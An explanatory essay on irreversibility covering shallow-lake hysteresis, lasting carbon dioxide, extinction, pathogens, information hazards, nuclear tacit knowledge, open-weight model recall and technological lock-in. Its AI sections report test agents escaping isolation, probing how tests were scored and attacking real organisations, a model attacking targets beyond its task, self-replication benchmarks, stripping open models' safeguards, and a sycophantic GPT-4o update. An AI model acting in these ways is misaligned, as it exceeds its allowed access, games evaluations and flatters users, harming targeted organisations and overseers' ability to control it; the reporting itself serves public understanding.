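Shallow lakes are the standard example. Phosphorus from sewage and farmland feeds algae, which cloud the water. Underwater plants keep the water clear by holding down the mud and competing with the algae for nutrients, but they die if the water becomes too cloudy for light to reach them. Suppose cloudiness is proportional to phosphorus, and a lake without plants is twice as cloudy as a lake with plants at the same phosphorus level. If the plants die when phosphorus reaches 0.20 milligrams per litre, the water becomes twice as cloudy as they can tolerate, and phosphorus must fall to 0.10 before they can grow again. Between 0.10 and 0.20, the lake can be either clear or murky,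 depending on which it was before.

These thresholds match those of Lake Veluwe, a Dutch lake with an average depth of 1.5 metres. According to Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*, the lake's plants disappeared in the late 1960s at phosphorus levels above 0.20 and returned only below 0.10. In 1979 water managers cut phosphorus inflow by about two thirds. The algae soon declined, but the water stayed murky because wind and bottom-feeding bream kept stirring up the mud. Plants later recolonised the shallows, and for some years clear and murky water lay side by side. The whole lake cleared only in about 1996, after fishermen had reduced the bream from 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare and zebra mussels, which filter the water, had returned.

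Reversal therefore took 17 years and a second measure, removing fish, that was unrelated to the original cause. Hysteresis can also protect a good state. When dredging and record rainfall clouded the lake in 2002, it cleared again the following year.

Ibelings and colleagues acknowledge that field data alone cannot prove what caused the changes, and they had to estimate some of the early plant cover from counts of the birds that fed on it. Researchers also disagree about how common such lakes are. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, reject the theory of two stable states as an explanation for how algae in shallow lakes vary over the long term. If they are right, most lakes respond more gradually than Lake Veluwe did, and reducing pollution alone is more likely to work.

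Hysteresis is hard to detect in advance. Rosier and colleagues (2021), whom Buhr and colleagues quote, point out that without prior knowledge of a system, one can generally tell whether it has passed a tipping point only by reducing the pressure and seeing whether it recovers. Someone who promises that a change is reversible may therefore be unable to check this until the change has happened.

### A thousand years of warming

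The IPCC's *Glossary* defines irreversibility by comparing the timescale of interest with the time recovery would take through natural processes alone. The definition therefore describes what happens if people only stop causing the damage, and leaves open whether they could repair it by other means.

Carbon dioxide is the most important example. Most of what people emit moves into the ocean and the land, but the IPCC estimates that 15 to 40 per cent will remain in the air for more than 1,000 years, and 10 to 25 per cent for about 10,000 years.

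Solomon, Plattner and colleagues (2009), in *Irreversible climate change due to carbon dioxide emissions*, calculated that if all emissions ended at once, temperatures would not fall significantly for at least 1,000 years. Carbon dioxide would trap less heat as it slowly left the air, but the ocean, which cools the air by absorbing heat, would also absorb less as it warmed. These two effects nearly cancel out because both depend on how fast surface water mixes with the deep ocean.

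While emissions are rising, about half of each tonne of carbon dioxide stays in the air. After 1,000 years about a fifth remains, so about 40 per cent of the peak increase in concentration is left. If the concentration rose from its pre-industrial 280 parts per million to 800, it would settle near 500. Even a peak of 450 would reduce dry-season rainfall in southern Europe, northern Africa and western Australia by 8 to 10 per cent. That is roughly the shortfall of the American Dust Bowl of the 1930s, but it would last for centuries instead of one or two decades. The concentration was about 385 when the paper appeared and has since passed 420.

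Warming from past emissions will last, but how much more follows depends on future emissions. *Irreversible Does Not Mean Unavoidable* (Matthews and Solomon, 2013) made this point to correct readers who thought irreversible warming meant that further warming was inevitable. The current best estimate is that the global average temperature would change little after emissions stop, although scientists are unsure whether it would rise or fall. Regional climates would continue to change. In the 1,000-year simulations in *Detectability of Post‐Net Zero Climate Changes* (King, 2025), the southern hemisphere keeps warming while the northern hemisphere cools.

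Solomon and colleagues defined "irreversible" as lasting beyond the year 3000, and they left out any technology that removes carbon dioxide from the air. Such technology could in principle lower temperatures, but in *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (2024), Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues doubt that it can do so at the necessary scale. They modelled how much carbon dioxide people would have to remove to bring warming back to 1.5 degrees by 2100 if emissions reached net zero around the middle of the century. The middle half of their results ranged from zero to 400 billion tonnes. Apart from tree planting, current methods remove about 2 million tonnes a year, and at that rate 400 billion tonnes would take 200,000 years. Warming is therefore practically irreversible at present, though not strictly so.

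Carbon removal would also leave some losses in place. *Continued permafrost ecosystem carbon loss under net-zero and negative emissions* reports that global temperature, rainfall and sea ice are largely reversible, with some hysteresis, but treats the carbon that escapes from thawing Arctic soils as an irreversible loss.

### Extinction and de-extinction

Extinction is the model case of strict irreversibility because it cannot be reversed on any timescale. An ice sheet can grow back over tens of thousands of years, but the species that died out when it melted will not return. Only living members of a species can produce more of them, so once the last has died, removing the cause of the extinction cannot bring the species back.

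Some biologists now hope to make extinction reversible. The last Pyrenean ibex, a wild goat, died in January 2000, but scientists had taken skin cells from her the year before. In 2003 they used the cells to produce a clone, which died of a lung defect within minutes. This is still the closest anyone has come to bringing back an extinct animal. Even a healthy clone would have had no mate, because all the cells came from one female.

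In April 2025 Colossal Biosciences announced that it had revived the dire wolf, which died out more than ten thousand years ago. Its scientists had made 20 changes to grey wolf genes to give the pups traits such as a larger body and a pale coat. Specialists in the dog family at the International Union for Conservation of Nature replied that the pups were neither dire wolves nor ecological substitutes for them.

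Whether such animals reverse an extinction depends on what counts as a substitute. An edited elephant that trampled snow and grazed the tundra might fill a mammoth's ecological role without being a mammoth. For a species that vanished recently and left frozen cells from many individuals, extinction may one day be only practically irreversible. For nearly all other extinct species, no one has such cells. Cloning also cannot restore what young animals learn from their elders, such as a migration route.

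### Closing the data centre and keeping the carbon

AI already affects the physical world through the electricity it uses. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of all electricity, and projected that they would use about 945 by 2030. Generating the electricity they used in 2024 released about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly half a per cent of the world's emissions from burning fuel. Most of the data centres' work that year was not AI, but AI is the main reason for the expected growth.

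Individual AI data centers have become very large. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, ranks xAI's Colossus 2 first among those in operation, at about 946 megawatts. A site that drew this much power all year would use 8.3 terawatt-hours. Gas plants emitting 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour would emit 3.3 million tonnes a year if they supplied all of it.

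If the owner closed such a site after ten years, workers could remove the chips within months and clear the land within a few years. But its power plants would have emitted 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and by the IPCC's estimate between 5 and 13 million of these would still be in the air a thousand years later. The same data centre running on wind or nuclear power would leave far less carbon behind. A data centre's irreversibility in this respect depends largely on its source of power, which its owner chooses separately from whether to build AI at all.

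Data centres' emissions are still small. By the usual estimate, a trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45 degrees, so the 2024 emissions of all data centres added less than a ten-thousandth of a degree. The IEA thinks that existing uses of AI, such as running power grids and factories more efficiently, could cut energy-related emissions in 2035 by about 5 per cent if they spread widely, though it saw nothing to ensure that they would. The warming from AI's emissions is real and lasting, but governments can treat these emissions like those from steel or air travel.

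### Diseases that stay

AI could do greater damage by helping someone create or spread a dangerous organism. Unlike carbon dioxide, a pathogen multiplies, so one infected traveller can start an epidemic.

How reversible an outbreak is depends on how the disease spreads and how soon people respond. The SARS epidemic of 2003 killed nearly 800 people, but health workers ended it within months, mainly because people were most infectious when they were visibly ill and could be isolated. The related virus that causes Covid-19 also spreads from people who feel well. It reached every continent and several animal species, and no government now expects to eliminate it. The World Health Organization estimated that it had caused about 15 million deaths by the end of 2021. Smallpox is the only human disease people have eradicated, and that took a worldwide campaign, an excellent vaccine and a virus with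 no animal host.

Pathogens can also destroy other species. A fungus that people unintentionally spread around the world, mostly through trade in live animals, has contributed to the decline of about 500 amphibian species, some 90 of which are thought to be extinct. Scientists identified the fungus only in the late 1990s, when many of the frogs had already disappeared.

How much AI adds to these dangers is uncertain. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is a developer's assessment of its own product. AI may also speed up vaccine design and outbreak detection, but these benefits do not fully offset the danger, since a vaccine that arrives after a disease has become established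 in animals can protect people while the disease persists in those animals.

### Software that goes on running

Some people fear that an AI system might spread like an invasive species. In 1859 a landowner in the Australian colony of Victoria released about two dozen rabbits for shooting. Within about seventy years their descendants had spread over most of the continent, and no government has managed to remove them, even with viruses that killed most of them for a time. After the first few years, banning the release of rabbits would have made no difference. If an AI system could copy itself to new computers and keep itself running, a decision to stop using it might also come too late.

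The analogy fails in an important respect, because rabbits find grass wherever they go, whereas a model runs only on a computer that someone has bought, connected and supplied with power. The most capable models need expensive specialised chips, which are concentrated in data centres whose owners keep track of what they run. An owner can stop a copy of a model by switching off the machine it runs on.

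In other respects software is harder to remove than rabbits. A copy can cross an ocean in minutes or lie on a disk for years and still work, and the computer's owner may not know it is running. Conficker, a malicious program that appeared in 2008, spread to millions of computers, and hundreds of thousands were still infected years later, although Microsoft had published a fix before the outbreak began. In theory people could have ended the infection in a day by switching off every computer in the world, but that would have done far more harm than the infection did, so it was practically irreversible for a long time. A capable AI system might also be able to plan and change its approach, which Conficker could not do.

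The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how close they are to replicating themselves. Its *RepliBench* (2025) tests the main abilities this requires: obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights, starting the copy elsewhere and keeping it running. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in nine groups on the hardest versions. It had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time but were improving fast. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that success rates on such tests had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025.

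A high score is weaker evidence than it seems, because a system would have to meet every requirement in turn while people tried to stop it. If it had an independent 60 per cent chance of meeting each of four requirements, it would meet all four only about 13 per cent of the time. The results also predate the much stronger models of 2026, so they are a poor guide to what those models could do.

### The containment failures of 2026

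Events in 2026 showed that AI agents can reach outside systems without anyone intending it. In July, agents attacked Hugging Face, which led OpenAI to pause some of its training. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

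In *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), the Anadolu Agency reported similar failures at Anthropic. It said three of the company's models had broken into real organisations during wrongly configured tests, beginning in April. Harmful code that one of them released ran on 15 systems.

These incidents are direct evidence about containment but only indirect evidence about self-replication. The agents were doing tests for their developers, who could shut them down by withdrawing computing power but had trouble noticing the breaches. OpenAI took a week after the attack to trace it to its own agents, and Anthropic disclosed its breaches more than three months after they began. If agents depend on their developer's computers, a week's delay in shutting them down allows only the damage they can do in that week. If a system could copy itself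 and the number of copies doubled every day, there would be 128 times as many after a week.

AI models will not necessarily learn to respect limits simply by becoming more capable. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) that the model attacked targets outside its task, without being asked to, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. No real system was at risk, and the released version has its filters on.

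### Human extinction

Human extinction is the extreme case of irreversibility because it would leave no one to attempt repairs or decide whether they were worth the effort. A plague that killed nine people in ten would be final for the dead, but the survivors could rebuild over the following centuries. If everyone died, even de-extinction would be impossible, because it needs a laboratory, people to work in it and a surrogate mother.

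Many people who work on AI take the possibility seriously. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Such a loss of power could also happen politically, without a physical catastrophe.

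In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers do not know how to give an AI system the goals they intend, and that a superintelligent system with other goals would use the Earth's resources in ways that left no room for people. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody would survive the first failure with superintelligence to learn from it.

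Others consider extinction very unlikely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of prediction) put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and that people will have time to find and correct its faults. They also distinguish a system's abilities from its power to act in the world, which people can restrict.

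*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND report, examines how AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. The report judges that this would be immensely difficult because people are numerous, adaptable and widely scattered, but it could not rule out extinction through pathogens or climate change. An AI would probably have to pursue extinction as a goal and be able to keep itself running without people. The report also expects the process to take long enough for people to notice and respond.

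None of these percentages is based on observed frequencies, because human extinction has never happened. The more useful disagreement is about whether AI will fail in small, correctable ways before it fails in a way that people cannot correct. The break-ins of 2026 give some support to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that the agents did limited damage and that their developers stopped them, investigated and published the results. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that this was possible because the agents could not yet survive being discovered.

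## Can published knowledge and released models be recalled?

Published information is hard to recall because so many copies exist, unlike an extinct species, which can't be brought back because nothing of it is left. Anyone who wants to recall a dangerous document has to find every copy, including hidden ones, and can never be sure that the search is complete.

### Why information does not come back

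Copying takes very little time or money compared with making the original. Training a leading AI model takes months and a great deal of money, but a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter fills one terabyte, which can be transferred in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second.

One surviving copy is also enough to replace all the others. Suppose 10,000 people hold a file, and a recall has a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each copy, independently of the rest. The recall has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of destroying them all. Even governments lose control of single copies. In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes how a student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a technical report on hydrogen bombs on the public shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. Officials had declassified it by mistake.

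People can sometimes do harm without a copy of the publication or model. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all a well-prepared person needs to do harm. An attention hazard comes from pointing out facts that are already public, because a warning about the worst methods saves someone who wants to do harm from searching through countless others.

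Showing that something is possible can help others do it. MacKenzie reports that the Soviet Union had only a modest atomic research programme until 1945, when the American bombs proved that such weapons were feasible. It then gave the programme top priority, though fear of the United States was another reason for this. In a milder example from AI, OpenAI in September 2024 presented o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but kept the training method secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, and published its weights and an account of its training. DeepSeek may have been working on this already, but it knew from o1 that the approach could succeed.

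Trying to suppress information can spread it further. In 1979 the American government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The lawsuit failed, and it drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of its guesses.

Published information can also become more dangerous over time. Bostrom points out that the genomes of smallpox, Ebola and the 1918 influenza virus are public, while machines that make DNA to order keep getting better and easier to obtain. A scientist who published a sequence when few laboratories could use it can't withdraw it now that many more laboratories can use it.

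### How to forget a bomb

Some knowledge is much harder to copy than published text. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, challenge the common belief that no one can uninvent the atomic bomb. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down, from tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together. Riding a bicycle is the usual example of tacit knowledge. If designing a bomb also depends on tacit knowledge, and designers stop working without training successors, part of the skill will be lost when they die.

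By 1943 the physics of an atomic bomb was largely settled, and the physicist Eugene Wigner told a colleague that designing the weapon would be easy once they had the material. The first plan for the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos provided for 43 people. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, because casting explosives, shaping metals and timing detonators proved far harder than expected.

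MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of American weapons laboratories. Their interviewees' computer programs had up to a million lines, but they considered a prediction good if it came within 25 per cent of the measured explosive yield. One gave up writing a secret textbook of weapons design because the subject was "too dynamic". A new designer needed about five years to become useful. The interviewees estimated that the United States had only about fifty to seventy experienced designers in the late 1980s.

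The spread of the bomb is a third kind of evidence. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their work, Mackenzie and Spinardi recall that the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet scientists set out to copy it with Stalin's full support, but still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Iraq bought much of the equipment it needed from Western companies, but after about fifteen years of work it still had no bomb when it lost the Gulf War in 1991.

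None of this isolates the effect of tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981. The designers had a reason to stress their own judgement, since some were arguing against a nuclear test ban that would have threatened their work. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that every country after the United States appears to have succeeded with its first test, which is hard to explain if the necessary skill is so difficult to acquire.

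An American experiment in the 1960s also counts against them. *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, in Nautilus, describes how the weapons laboratory at Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. By 1967 they had a credible design. But they never had to build it, and when they wanted to test a component, Livermore's experts worked out what the result would have been. The experiment shows that explicit knowledge is enough to design a weapon on paper, while much of MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence concerns building one.

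They conclude that after a break of perhaps two generations, a state that wanted nuclear weapons would have to reinvent them instead of copying them. It would still know that such weapons work, could borrow skills from nuclear power and conventional explosives, and might find a simpler route to a crude device. Lost skill would therefore slow rearmament without preventing it. Disarmament is a rare case in which people want a change to be irreversible, and campaigners can still make use of this loss of skill. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex so thoroughly that no one can easily rebuild it.

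### The bird flu papers

Officials have the best chance of controlling information before anyone publishes it, but even then the chance can be small, as a dispute over influenza research showed in 2011 and 2012. The H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the nearly 600 people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever spread between people. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as humans do. In August 2011, Fouchier's team submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*.

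In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the mutations and methods that would let others repeat the work. In Bostrom's terms, the board accepted the idea hazard and tried to contain the data hazard. It could do little to contain the idea, because Fouchier had already described his main result at a conference in September.

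The journals held the papers back while officials looked for a way to share the details only with scientists who had a good reason to see them, but the officials never found a workable one. In February 2012 experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a delay. In March the board considered revised versions and changed its mind, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June. Both papers included the mutations and the methods, so the board's first recommendation had only delayed the important details, by four to six months.

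Supporters of publication argued that health workers could look for the published mutations in wild birds. No one is known to have misused the papers, although this may be because few people have the skills to do the work. The researchers also agreed in January 2012 to pause such experiments, initially for 60 days, and chose to end the pause after a year. They could reverse that decision, but no one can now undo the publication of the mutations.

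The board could only advise, and most of its members were scientists. Bostrom thinks scholars are likely to be biased in favour of their own fields, and that outsiders should take part in any decision to steer research away from dangerous knowledge. He also warns that secrecy leads to corruption and that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He does not say which consideration should prevail.

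### Four things a developer can make available

An AI developer can publish a research idea, publish a model's weights, keep the weights to itself, or sell access to the model as a service. Some of these choices are much easier to reverse than others.

| | Who can withdraw it | How fast | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research idea | No one | Never | The idea, and the knowledge that it works |
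| Open weights | The developer and the websites that host the files, for their own copies only | Hours or days | Every copy that someone has downloaded |
| Weights held by one company | The company, or a government that can compel it | Hours to stop using them, longer to delete every backup | Nothing, unless someone has stolen or leaked them |
| Access to a service | The company | Minutes or hours | The answers that users have kept |

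In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, and Google could not take it back. Someone who has read the paper still needs chips, data and engineers with experience of large training runs to build a model, and some of that experience is tacit. If every company stopped training large models for two generations, later engineers might have to relearn part of the craft, much as MacKenzie and Spinardi expect of bomb designers. They would relearn it faster than bomb designers would, because much more of the craft is in code that anyone can run.

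Model weights are hard to recall because they combine the worst features of tacit and written knowledge. No one can write down what a model has learned as a set of rules, yet anyone can copy it exactly. A state that stole the drawings of a bomb still had to train people to build it, but a person who downloads a model's weights gets its abilities at once. We also can't count on old models to disappear. *Wasting Assets*, in the London Review of Books, notes that technologies most often disappear because something better replaces them, but a better model will usually be able to do the same harm.

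Hardware limits the use of open weights for a time. The largest models need several expensive chips, so most people run them through hosting companies, which a government can order to stop. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year. A government would then have to search private homes to stop people from using models that capable.

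A company can recall weights it keeps to itself only as long as its security holds. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its model LLaMA. Within about a week, someone had posted them for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but it could not retrieve the copies, and LLaMA has been an open model in practice ever since.

A model offered as a service is the easiest kind to withdraw. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and found that the new version flattered users excessively. It began restoring the old version three days after the update. But users keep the answers they have already received, and a competitor can use a large collection of answers to train its own model, a method called distillation. Shutting down the service stops the competitor from collecting more answers but does not remove what its model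 has already learned.

### Why a safety fix does not reach a downloaded copy

A company that runs its model as a service can replace it for all users at once, whether or not they want the new one. It can also filter requests, detect patterns of misuse and close accounts.

A downloaded model is a file on someone else's disk, and it works without any connection to the developer. The developer can publish a safer version, but each user decides whether to install it. Careful users probably will, but people who want help with a crime, whom the safer version is meant to stop, have good reason to keep the old one. Phone makers can update phones because the phones regularly connect to the makers' servers and run software that installs the updates. A developer could add a similar mechanism to the program that runs a model, but anyone with the weights can run them with a different program.

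Users can also remove a model's safeguards. They can leave out the filters that run alongside it, and they can often undo its training to refuse dangerous requests by training it further on a few examples. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* also mentions that safeguards on open models are easy to bypass because no one controls access.

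Filtering a model's training data before release can make misuse harder, but it doesn't rule it out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts about biological threats from a model's training data. The model then resisted a substantial amount of later training meant to restore the knowledge, but it could still use dangerous information that someone gave it.

Security fixes that reach users late are a growing problem for ordinary software, and open models make it worse. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks when the developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. Attacks on six releases cost roughly $1,000 each. Publishing a fix is an attention hazard because it shows attackers where the fault is. Firefox's developers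 can respond by delivering fixes faster, but Z.ai cannot recall the copies of its model that people have already downloaded.

### How far behind open models are

Open models are months behind the best closed ones, so withdrawing a closed model would remove its abilities from general use only briefly.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged behind closed ones by an average of three months, based on an index that combines many tests into one score. In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months, or 8 points on the index. The open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when the Chinese company Moonshot released it in April 2026, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 in November 2025.

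The estimated lag between open and closed models is somewhat longer for hacking. The UK AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On longer simulated attacks it matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. That is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in the institute's earlier tests. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, also matched older closed systems. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it was released, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

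The lag is no shorter in the newest estimates. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on hacking. In September, it found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. These tests differ from the general index, so they do not prove that the gap is widening.

All of these figures compare an open model with past closed models, so they do not measure how long open models will need to catch up with today's best closed model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that, on a different index, GLM-5.2 scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had scored 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap it found to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. If open models improve at that pace, they will need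 about eight months to close the gap.

Public tests may also overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and suggests that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from results that overstate the gap, because testers sometimes run open models through outside companies whose versions perform worse than the original. A range of four to eight months is probably a safer estimate of the gap than any single figure.

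### What withdrawing a closed model achieves

Suppose open models match each new closed model L months after its release, and a company withdraws its model after t months. The model's abilities are then unavailable for L − t months. If the lag is four months, withdrawing the model on the first day makes them unavailable for four months, withdrawing it after three months makes them unavailable for one, and withdrawing it after four months doesn't make them unavailable at all. If the lag is eight months, withdrawing the model after three months still makes them unavailable for five.

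The calculation depends on several assumptions.

- No other company offers an equally capable closed model. This is often false. In Epoch AI's table, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 when Google released it on 19 February 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.7 on 5 March. If Google had withdrawn its model at once, the world would have lacked that level of ability for two weeks. The scores are uncertain by several points, so we cannot be sure which model was better, but the two were plainly close.
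- Developers of open models do not depend on the closed one. If they rely on distillation, withdrawing the closed model early will slow them down, and the ability will stay away for longer.
- The average lag holds for the ability in question. AISI reports that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, in April 2026. GLM-5.2 matched models from before that jump, so its lag does not tell us when an open model will match Mythos Preview.
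- People who would misuse the ability can run the open model. Those without good hardware or a willing host may have to wait longer.

A lag of a few months can still give software companies time to repair faults that a new model has found before criminals have a model that finds them too. The Decoder reports AISI's warning that a shorter lag leaves defenders less time. But a government that wants to keep an ability out of circulation for years has to restrain every developer that could produce it, and many of the leading open developers are in China, where an American order would not bind them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a voluntary White House scheme that reviews certain closed models for hacking risks but reportedly does not yet cover open ones. A scheme that covers only closed models can delay the spread of an ability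 by no more than the lag.

By the same reasoning, the open releases that matter most are the first at each level of ability, because those are the irreversible steps. If an equally capable open model already exists, publishing another adds little that anyone would want to recall. But publishing the weights of the best model in the world reduces the lag to zero for everything that model can do. A rule that treated all open models alike would burden many harmless releases to catch the first ones.

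### The case for open release

Defenders of open models can accept that a released model cannot be recalled. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that critics should measure marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds to what people could already do with search engines, older models and ordinary tools. They found little evidence of added harm for most kinds of misuse. Models have become much more capable since then, so that finding may no longer hold, but marginal risk is still the right thing to measure.

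Open weights also have benefits that a service cannot fully match. Researchers can look inside a model, repeat each other's experiments on the same version and find faults that its developer missed. A hospital can use a model without sending patients' records to another company. The permanence that makes open weights dangerous is also useful to honest users, because no supplier can take the model away from them.

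Released models can also help with defence. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit organisation SaferAI finds this overstated, because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot adapt that quickly. Both can be right, because a company with skilled engineers can benefit from a tool that a small clinic would not know how to use. Openness helps defenders most if someone turns the models into protection that ordinary organisations can install.

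A more fundamental argument for publishing models is that if only a few companies or governments have the most capable AI, they may gain an advantage over everyone else that is harder to reverse than most misuse. In 2024, Mark Zuckerberg gave this as a reason for publishing Meta's models. Meta has since kept some of its models closed, including Muse Spark in April 2026. Outsiders therefore cannot rely on a company's policy of openness to last, only on the models it has already published, because it cannot take those back.

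Option value seems to favour keeping weights closed for now, because a company can still publish them later but cannot recall them once they are out. Advocates of openness can reply that this option belongs to the company. If the public later decides that too few people control AI, the company may refuse to publish and be powerful enough to get away with it. Withholding the weights is therefore reversible for society only if someone else can compel their release. One compromise is to keep a new model closed while others prepare defences against its misuse, then require the developer to publish the weights by a fixed date unless an independent body finds that the danger is still too great. The developer would then no longer control the option alone. But the independent body would need its own copy of the weights or firm legal power over the company, and it would have to secure one of these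 before the company became too powerful to compel.

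## Can a society stop using AI once it depends on it?

A government may be able to withdraw an AI system and still find that people can no longer manage without it. A hospital that has dismissed the typists who wrote up its doctors' notes cannot stop using its transcription software on the day it learns of a fault. Going back becomes harder as people arrange their work around the technology, even if nothing physical has changed for good and no dangerous file is in circulation. Economists have studied this kind of lock-in since the 1980s, mostly in typewriters, railways and video recorders.

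### How a small lead becomes permanent

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. At first they use both, but once enough drivers happen to choose one side, the rest join them. No one can predict which side that will be, and it may not be the better one. After everyone has settled on a side, a small reward for switching would persuade nobody.

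*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) made the model famous. In the model, technologies A and B compete for adopters, who arrive one at a time in random order. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but everyone also gains more from a technology that many others have already chosen. Each person chooses whichever technology is better for them when they arrive and keeps it.

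Suppose people choose between two technologies, A and B. Each person values the one they prefer at 10 and the other at 8, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. If three people have chosen A and none has chosen B, a newcomer who prefers B gets 11 from A and only 10 from B, and so chooses A. Newcomers who prefer A choose it too. From then on everyone chooses A, so its lead keeps growing.

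Each new adopter is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one, until one side leads by three. A and B begin with equal chances of winning. A lead of one raises A's chance to two thirds, and a lead of two raises it to five sixths. The contest lasts nine adopters on average. In *Path Dependence*, Puffert gives a version in which it takes ten earlier adopters to add 1 to a technology's payoff. The lead must then pass 20, and the contest lasts about 440 adopters on average. A market therefore stays open longer when people gain less from each other's choices.

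Once a market has locked in to one technology, the subsidy needed to switch it to another grows with every new adopter. For example, if technology A leads technology B by 10 adopters, a subsidy for B must exceed 8 to get even someone who prefers B to choose it, and if A leads by 20, the subsidy must exceed 18. Arthur warns that small subsidies therefore achieve nothing, while a large one can swing the whole market to B and drive out A.

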